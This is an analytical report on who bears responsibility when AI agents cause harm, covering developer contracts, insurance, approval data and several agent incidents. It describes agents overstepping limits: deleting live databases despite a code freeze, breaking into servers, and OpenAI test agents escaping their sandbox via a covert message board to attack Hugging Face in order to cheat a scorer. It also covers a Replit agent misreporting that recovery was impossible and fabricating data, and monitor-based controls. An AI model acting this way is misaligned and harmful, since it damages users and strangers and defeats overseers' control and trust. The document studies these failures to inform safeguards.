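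None of the seven practices depends on understanding a model's inner workings. Shavit and colleagues warned that the practices were not enough even for 2023's systems and did not cover protecting agents from hijacking.

### What usage policies require

Developers now impose some of these practices on their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations about individuals before a customer delivers or acts on them. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must tell the person concerned that it used AI. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026).

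These rules cover eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. The logistics company that turned a summariser into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to follow them now if the tool ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. The AI Act's duties for such a tool do not begin until December 2027.

In insurance, the usage policy covers decisions on the outcome of a claim. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, where the law allows it, because the decision favours the claimant. A person must review any refusal or reduced payment. Human review is thus reserved for decisions where a mistake would hurt the claimant, while the insurer bears the cost of mistaken payments. It is less clear whether the policy also covers sorting claims into urgent and routine, since sorting does not decide the outcome but a delay can harm the claimant.

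The policy has separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits such as maximum speed, force or dose. If Claude ordered a robot arm to move too fast, the controller would block the command, whatever the reason for it. Winther and Fredriksen recommend this kind of independent safeguard.

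Other developers have similar rules for high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar customers from automating such decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. They also bar tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. xAI's April 2026 consumer terms restrict high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety, legal rights or well-being, according to *Express disclaimer*, Loyal Agents' survey of developers' terms.

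These policies are hard to enforce. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn them, limit their access or cut them off, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a recruiter spent ten minutes or ten seconds reviewing a ranking. Marks & Clerk ask whether contract terms are enough or whether governments need to regulate and enforce. The hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues suggests that even an honest review may achieve little. Anthropic's policy does not call for customers to test their reviewers.

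### Who pays under the contracts

Developers use usage policies to set out what customers must do and commercial contracts to divide the cost when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding whether Claude's outputs suit its purpose, including whether they need human review. Anthropic does not promise that the outputs are accurate. Its usage policy also makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply with it.

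Meta's Commercial Terms, effective 30 October 2026, use stronger language. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, they make customers "solely responsible" for the risks of using Meta's AI features and for any content that results. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a clause with matching wording, which makes business customers "solely responsible" for AI errors, and attributes it to the updated commercial terms of "one of the biggest builders" of agents. A business accepts Meta's terms by continuing to use its products for commercial purposes.

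Both companies also use indemnities, which are promises to defend another party against certain claims and pay the resulting costs. Meta's indemnity is in separate terms for Business Agents, which can answer a company's customers on services such as WhatsApp.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the output? | The customer must judge whether it is suitable | The customer is "solely responsible" |
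| Which claims must the customer cover? | Claims related to its inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims arising from its use of Business Agents or their content |
| What can the customer recover? | Up to the last 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits and other indirect losses | No lost profits, indirect losses or punitive damages, as far as the law allows |

Suppose an IT firm pays Anthropic $60,000 a year and uses Claude to maintain its clients' databases. Claude deletes one by mistake, and the client loses $2 million. The client can sue the IT firm, but the firm's contract with Anthropic lets it recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss. Much of the loss may also count as lost profits, which the contract excludes.

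The firm could be worse off if its agent breaks into a stranger's server to finish a task. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised access to computer systems and makes users responsible for their agents' actions. If the stranger sues Anthropic, the firm may have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, even though nobody told the agent to break in. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the firm's bill could exceed $60,000. The firm could reply that the indemnity does not cover any part of the claim that Anthropic caused by breaching the contract or the law.

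In return, Anthropic promises to defend customers if someone claims that their authorised, paid use of Claude infringes intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to this promise either. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how such promises became standard in 2023, when Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others adopted them. Developers choose the training data and customers cannot inspect it, which is a good reason for developers to bear this risk. Customers cannot inspect the model either, but developers do not make a similar promise about harmful mistakes. They could argue that the harm from a mistake depends much more on how the customer uses the model, since a wrong number that might be harmless in a draft email could be fatal in a drug dose.

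OpenAI has placed similar responsibilities on its business customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made them responsible for everything that happened under their accounts, including what their own users did. Under the services agreement of January 2026, OpenAI and the customer are not each other's agents, according to Loyal Agents. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a Business Hub, which shows companies how their websites appear in ChatGPT and offers them their own chatbots. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that lawyers objected to how many claims the terms required businesses to give up. OpenAI then narrowed the waiver to claims arising from a business's own chatbot. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for money under the new version, though this might not be practical.

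Individual users have little protection. Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four make the user bear the risk of relying on the output. Google limits its liability for Gemini to the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees, and xAI limits its liability for Grok to the greater of $100 or the fees paid. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the site's new terms made users solely responsible for whatever their agents do or fail to do, as *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports.

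Existing American law would also do little for the user with the ticket to Japan. Dickinson Wright explain that the law generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and that nearly every state recognises contracts software makes without human review, so she is probably responsible for the purchase. Responsibility for break-ins is harder to assign, because computer crime laws usually require intent or knowledge, and a company may not know what its agent is doing. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that could make both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them liable for hacking by those agents.

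A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. The owner of the server the agent broke into never accepted Anthropic's liability cap and could sue Anthropic for the full loss, if the law provides a claim.

### Whether these terms meet OpenAI's aim

The contracts formally meet Shavit and colleagues' request by making the customer accountable when its agent causes harm. But Shavit and colleagues wanted accountability to reduce harm efficiently, which depends on whether the accountable party can prevent it. Grote, Parker and Crowston centre their theory on this in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*. They define control as being able to understand a situation, predict what will happen and influence it. They argue that risk rises when accountable people lack control, or when people who have control are not accountable.

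A customer controls part of the risk. It decides whether an agent may spend money, which databases it can reach and who approves its actions. It also knows better than the developer how much damage a mistake would do. It makes sense to hold the customer responsible for an agent that it gave unlimited access to a client's only copy of a database, but only the developer can retrain the model.

Suppose a flaw in a model will cost each of 10,000 customers $1,000 on average, or $10 million in total. Each customer could avoid its loss through extra checks, but these cost $3,000, so no customer will pay for them. The developer could remove the flaw for $2 million, but will do so only if that saves it at least as much in compensation, lost sales or damage to its reputation. If the developer bears none of the $10 million, nobody acts, and the customers suffer losses that a $2 million repair would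 have prevented.

Developers can answer that customers will leave if a model makes too many serious mistakes. That risk may push developers to prevent common errors, which customers notice and can compare across models, but it does less to prevent rare ones. A model that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks may look the same to most customers as one that never does, even though the difference matters greatly across all customers. Developers can also argue that without caps they would have to charge every customer for the risks of the most dangerous uses. That is a good reason to limit liability, but not to set the limit at one year's fees in particular, or to make the customer cover claims caused by a flaw in the model.

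Grote and colleagues recommend that developers and users share information and negotiate control and accountability throughout a system's life. Meta's terms don't allow such negotiation, and a business that disagrees with them can only stop using the products. Large buyers have more bargaining power. Anthropic, for example, may adapt its restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. A small company might do better by limiting what the agent can do than by trying to change the contract.

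### What insurers cover

A customer that can't pass the risk back to the developer may try to insure it. General liability policies often did not mention AI, which left room to argue that they covered it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. Two companies with the same AI agent may therefore have different cover, so a business has to check its own policy.

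Insurers have good reason to worry when many of their customers use the same model. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that systems with similar training could all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and set its prices to cover them. If they all come from one shared flaw, the average is the same, but the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year, which could bankrupt it.

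Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for companies facing claims over an AI tool that underperforms. The insurer assesses the tool beforehand, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below its original level, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Neither party has to know how the model works, but they need reliable measurements of its performance at the start and after the loss. Such a policy suits a chatbot with a defined job and a known rate of correct answers, but offers less to a company whose agent meets its usual standard and then makes one ruinous mistake.

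### Whether safety belongs to the model or its use

The contracts treat safety largely as a matter of how customers use a model. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for that view, though not in defence of such contracts. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The text may look like an ordinary business message, and the harm may lie in a link or attachment that the model never sees. A model that refused every request that could aid fraud would also refuse much legitimate work.

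Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email filters, where more of the context is visible. They argue that tests of a model alone cannot establish whether it is safe, because that depends on who uses it, for what, and with which other protections, though they do not argue that developers should stop testing. Six of the seven practices fit their conclusion, since they mainly concern the product around the model or the people who use it.

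Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers also need to examine the inner workings of powerful models. In his view, they cannot otherwise predict or rule out harmful tendencies such as deception, and a model that deceives people may also behave in ways that hide it. Amodei wants tools that work like a brain scan, and he set a goal for them to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He warned that very capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

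As early evidence, he described an experiment in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment showed that the tools can be useful, but those teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas a developer examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. Using a model to write a phishing email is misuse: the model does what a person asks, and the person means harm. The model's internal computations would not show what the sender plans to do with the email, so interpretability would not help much. If an agent breaks into a server when its user wanted only a routine task completed, it causes harm that nobody asked for. The same tendency could appear wherever people use the model, and only the developer can remove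 it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument to harm that nobody intends. They pointed to controls used on other engineered systems, such as minimal permissions, monitoring and automatic shutdown. They also expected businesses to hold back from using systems they could not control, because these would make too many costly errors. This argument is strong where the controls are simple and independent of the model, such as a speed limit on a robot arm, which works whatever the model outputs. It is weaker for an agent with internet access and hacking skills, because the controls are themselves software that the agent may be able to defeat.

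The 2026 surveys by Bengio, Barez and their colleagues do not fully support relying on either tests or explanations of a model's inner workings, because models increasingly recognise tests and the methods for looking inside them are still too limited. A developer that relied only on tests could miss a fault that appears after release, but no developer could release a large model today if it first had to explain fully how the model works.

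The companies' conduct in 2026 combines both views. Anthropic's usage policy relies on reviewers, stop controls and independent limits, none of which requires the interpretability its chief executive calls urgent. Dickinson Wright report that OpenAI, defending a lawsuit over its agents' hacking, has pointed out that it held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Holding a model back makes sense only if some of the danger would remain however carefully customers used it.

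The case for relying on controlled use is convincing for a tool with a narrow job and firm limits, such as one that drafts replies for a clerk to check. It is much weaker for a highly capable agent that works unsupervised on live systems. If such agents need to be examined from the inside, customers cannot do it, because they do not have the model's parameters and Anthropic forbids its customers to reverse engineer its services. Only the developer, or outside experts it gives access to, can do the work, and the developer has less reason to pay for it if customers bear most of the losses.

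## Coding agents with access to live systems

Customers can decide which of their systems an agent may change, even though they cannot examine the model inside it. This decision matters most for coding agents, which write software and run commands, sometimes directly on the databases a business depends on. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live data without being asked to.

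### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, used it in July 2025 to build an app around a database of business contacts. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent made changes he hadn't requested, overwrote code and invented data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he was still fairly positive, because he liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas.

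Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted the live database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. According to Lemkin, as reported in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent also produced false reports and made-up user data, and told him that recovery was impossible.

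The agent was wrong that the data could not be restored. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature, which returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, and a user who kept believing it might have given up on recoverable records.

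His screenshots also show the agent describing a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and saying it had "panicked". Such explanations are poor evidence of what led to the deletion because agents can make them up.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company then separated customers' development databases from their live ones and made rollback safer, as Geeks Around Globe reports.

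### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent had destroyed the company's data the previous afternoon. He identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The data were on the servers of the hosting company Railway.

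Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent that was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in the login credentials. Instead of asking for help, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. It used an access token that it had found, and PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed.

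Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so a single call removed them too, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains. The deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, until Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation.

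In both cases the agent could delete live data, and the only safeguard was written instructions. The other causes differ. Lemkin's agent worked directly on the live database, and he didn't know that he could restore the data. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the token worked outside it, and the backups were deleted along with the data. Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model, but his own company was also partly responsible because it left a powerful token where the agent could access it.

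### Why an instruction is not a limit

The model received Lemkin's freeze as text, along with the code, the earlier conversation and the results of previous commands, and computed its next output from all of it. Training makes a model likely to follow instructions but does not guarantee it, and an agent that works all day has many chances to fail. If an agent violates a freeze once in 10,000 actions and takes 500 actions a day, its user can expect a violation about every 20 days.

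A permission limits the agent from outside the model, like a speed limit in a robot arm's controller. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, the database server will reject any delete command the model outputs. To test this limit, the operator can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a dummy record, which requires no knowledge of the model.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the same advice to companies that use agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first published in January and revised in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends access controls that prevent an agent from using a tool, rather than prompts that tell it not to. Where a company has to rely on something weaker, it should add monitoring or human review. Instructions are still useful for matters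 that permissions can't express, such as a preference for simple code.

### Controls that would have helped

An ordinary company can set up most of the following controls without access to the model. Several are among the seven practices OpenAI proposed in 2023.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | The agent would have deleted only test data | The company had a test system, but the token also worked on live data |
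| Credentials with only the rights the task needs | The database would have refused the deletion | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Lemkin could have said no, if he had read the request | Staff could have said no, if they had read the request |
| A log of every action | Lemkin could have checked the agent's false reports against it | Staff could have learned what happened without asking the agent |
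| Spending and time limits | Little effect on a single deletion | Little effect on a single deletion |
| A stop control | Lemkin could have halted the agent once he noticed something wrong | Nine seconds was too short |
| Tested backups | Lemkin would have known that he could restore the data | A copy stored elsewhere would have survived |

Spending and time limits address a different failure, such as an agent repeating an unsuccessful step all night. A stop control helps when damage builds up gradually. Logs and backups don't prevent failures, but they help even when nobody foresaw the cause, provided that the agent's credentials cannot alter them. The backup schedule determines how much data a company can lose. If PocketOS had copied its data to a separate account every six hours, it would have lost at most six hours of bookings in the deletion. Staff also need to practise restoring a copy,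 or they may discover only during an outage that it is incomplete.

IMDA's framework starts earlier, with the decision whether to use an agent at all. A company should consider how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on factors such as what data the agent can access and whether its actions can be reversed. Mistakes are more likely when the task is more complex or the agent has more autonomy to choose its own steps. The company should then limit the agent, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and no more permissions than the person who authorises it.

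One of the framework's examples is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act alone, with a human audit of a sample every two weeks |
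| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems or permissions | Nothing |

PocketOS's task resembled those in the middle group, where Dayos would have required an engineer's approval before any repair. The incident also exposes a weakness in sorting by type of request, because the agent took an unusual action during a routine task. A company that sorts requests this way still has to enforce limits on the actions themselves, so that an agent working on a password reset cannot delete a database.

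### How carefully people approve

Approval adds little protection if nobody reads the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic has published two sets of measurements from Claude Code, its coding agent.

The earlier set, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises the results. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. The longest 0.1% of unattended work stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

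The approval figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting because it never suited them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Watching can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would have been too late to help PocketOS.

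The later measurements are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some things closely, though they may reject plans for reasons other than safety.

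An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second AI system, called a classifier, to check each action and block those that look destructive or irreversible. The table below is based on the published totals.

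| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, catching 6, or about 5%. Together, the two checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. A company that uses both therefore cannot assume that one will make up for the other's failures.

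Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have read less carefully than someone guarding her own company's database. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, possibly based on the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

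In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that reviewers should receive few such requests, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even 17% is low, so a company should not rely on approval where it could restrict the agent's permissions instead. IMDA advises keeping requests short, stating the risk in them, and tracking how often reviewers refuse and how quickly they answer.

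### Judgment as a limited supply

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) offers a philosophical account of when to hand work to an opaque system. It treats judgment as a limited resource that difficult decisions use up and rest restores. Decisions use less of it as a person gains experience. Someone who has run out overlooks information and makes dangerous mistakes.

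Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, people should not deploy an opaque system, because they cannot predict its behaviour well enough. Their main example is a military commander whose adversary is mobilising forces but has not yet attacked. She should make all the critical decisions herself as long as she can make them well. If she expects that she won't be able to, she should first look for help from predictable software or colleagues. She should delegate to an opaque system only if that help is not enough, and then within limits that reflect how well she understands the system.

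The decline from 17% to 5% fits this account, but another possible explanation is that testers learned to expect harmless requests after seeing 50 of them. Rest would restore depleted judgment, but it would not change that expectation. The expectation might change if someone occasionally planted a dangerous request, much as an employer could plant wrong scores to test a recruiter.

Wood and Rebera's rule for detecting excessive delegation is harder to accept. They imagine a meter of judgment that runs from 100 to 0, and hold that a person who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, because otherwise she delegated unnecessarily. They intend the rule partly to protect skills by keeping delegation rare, although they concede that people may still lose the skill for a task they always delegate first. But an engineer who has no judgment left at the end of the day can't deal with a database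 that is deleted a few minutes later, so it would be safer to keep some in reserve.

Wood and Rebera also make a broad exception to the default against opaque systems, allowing one when it clearly improves results or saves effort. Most companies would claim that of their coding agents. Their idea is more useful for deciding which actions people should be asked to approve. A developer who has to approve 100 file edits a day uses her judgment on changes she could easily undo, and has less left for the one request that would delete customer records.

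### Who pays when an assistant breaks in

Backups can restore data but cannot undo a leak or compensate a customer. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) considers who should bear such losses under private law, mainly Singapore's. It records the views of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

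In the paper's main example, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She gives it access to a document with her contact and card details, stored with a cloud provider, Z, and instructs it to ask her before any high-impact action. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document.

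The break-in prolongs Z's outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it had labeled the break-in a high-impact action. It went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

To win compensation for negligence, Z and its customers must show that a party owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that was not too remote.

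#### Duty and reasonable care

The group generally agreed that each party could foresee its carelessness might cause damage. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the two sides. Y has no dealings with Z's customers, and a duty to them could amount to a duty to everyone. However, companies that sell agents to the mass market know their products will affect strangers, and their customers expect them to fix security flaws. Some members thought that the more control a company has over an agent, the stronger the case for a duty.

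If there is a duty, reasonable care depends on what each party controls.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | Obstacle to a claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing where this fails | It is far removed from Alice's task and from the victims |
| Maker of the browser tool | Supplying a tool that works, perhaps with some harmful sites blocked | The tool worked as intended |
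| Company Y | Testing the agent, building in human approval and disclosing the remaining risks | It may have done all this, and it warned Alice of unexpected actions |
| Alice | Giving sensible instructions and perhaps watching the agent | She told it to ask first |
| Cloud provider Z | Protecting its servers | It met the industry's security standard |

Z is in the table because its customers, who are only claimants, might sue it, and because any carelessness by Z could reduce what it recovers from others.

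The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Such a user would be unlikely to stay up until midnight to watch an assistant she bought to save time. Her safeguard was only an instruction in a prompt. IMDA's framework warns companies not to rely on such instructions, but Alice could not have enforced hers unless Y had provided a way. Y was better placed to make the agent wait for her answer, which seems the most promising basis for a claim.

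#### Foreseeability

A court would also ask whether the loss was foreseeable. It normally looks at the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. In IMDA's example, a company that uses a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee financial loss, and that may be enough.

The result therefore depends on how the court describes the harm. Financial loss from a faulty assistant is easy to foresee, but a cyberattack by a booking assistant is not. The group thought it arguable that the break-in was too abnormal an escalation to be foreseeable. Some members answered that everyone in the chain knows that agents behave unpredictably and accepts the risk. If that were enough to make a harm foreseeable, any harm would count, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Since the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents have broken into another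 company's systems during a test, which makes an unrequested break-in harder to call unforeseeable, although those agents were doing a hacking exercise rather than booking a class.

#### Causation

The claimants must also show that a particular party's failure caused the harm. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the agent would have ignored a better instruction too. But such text can be misleading, and IMDA notes that more reliable evidence may require studying the model's internal computations, which would complicate proof. Some members thought it may be impossible to find out what went wrong.

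That difficulty is greatest for a claim that the developer trained the model badly. A claim against Y for leaving out an enforced approval step would be much easier to prove, because an expert could run the agent on a copy of the system with and without the step and see whether the break-in still occurred. For the browser tool, the expert could test in the same way whether blocking a site would have stopped the agent.

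Older software cases offer limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore court upheld the trades because the programmer on the winning side had not known of any such mistake when he wrote the code. His program did exactly what he had written, but nobody programmed the agent to break into Z's servers, so a court has no comparable state of mind to examine.

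#### Liability without fault

Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents. But in Alice's case everyone may have taken reasonable care, which would leave the victims without a negligence claim. Under strict liability, they could recover damages without proving fault. One version would make a designated company pay first and then let it seek contributions from the others.

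Some members objected that companies would face open-ended risks, and that those that test their agents carefully would be treated the same as those that don't. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, written by the deputy chief executive of GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, goes further, arguing that the incentive to test properly would disappear. This overstates the problem, because a company that must pay for every break-in saves money by preventing them. The worry about open-ended risk is stronger, since one agent can harm thousands of strangers. The group discussed capping the amount companies pay, or restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products.

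Another option is to keep negligence as the test for liability but make it easier to prove, through record-keeping duties and legal presumptions in the victim's favour. For example, if Y could not produce its agent's logs, a court might presume that Y had been careless unless Y proved otherwise.

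## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In May, IMDA had described a similar hypothetical case, in which an assistant breaks into a cloud provider's servers.

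In IMDA's example, several companies or Alice could be to blame. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and assigned the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. It could retrain the models, read the text of their reasoning and shut down the computers they ran on, which is more control than any customer has. It also had no customer to whom it could pass the losses by contract.

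### From the first warning to the disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are using such a board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
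| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected. |
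| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved. |

The agents obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also misused an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

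### Scale and motive

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

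The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used this way, which the test's makers had not realised. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

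Within hours the agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained.

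The evidence for this motive is mostly the agents' messages and written reasoning, which can mislead. It is better evidence than in the Replit case, where an agent explained itself afterwards, because these agents wrote while they worked and their actions over several days matched what they wrote. However, Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

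### What the agents were allowed to do

The agents were allowed to attack one target program inside the test environment. They were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, and many acknowledged these limits in their written reasoning. One agent noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it had received authorisation, though no person had given any. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

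The agents that went ahead resemble the one that ignored Jason Lemkin's code freeze, but OpenAI had used more than instructions to restrain them. It had also cut them off from the internet, and it says it had tested the environment. The agents got past these restrictions by finding previously unknown flaws in another company's software. A read-only database account would have stopped Lemkin's agent, but OpenAI was testing its agents for the skill needed to get around such limits.

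OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have, to measure everything the models could do. In later experiments, its standard instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut in the number of attackers would still have left seven of the 700.

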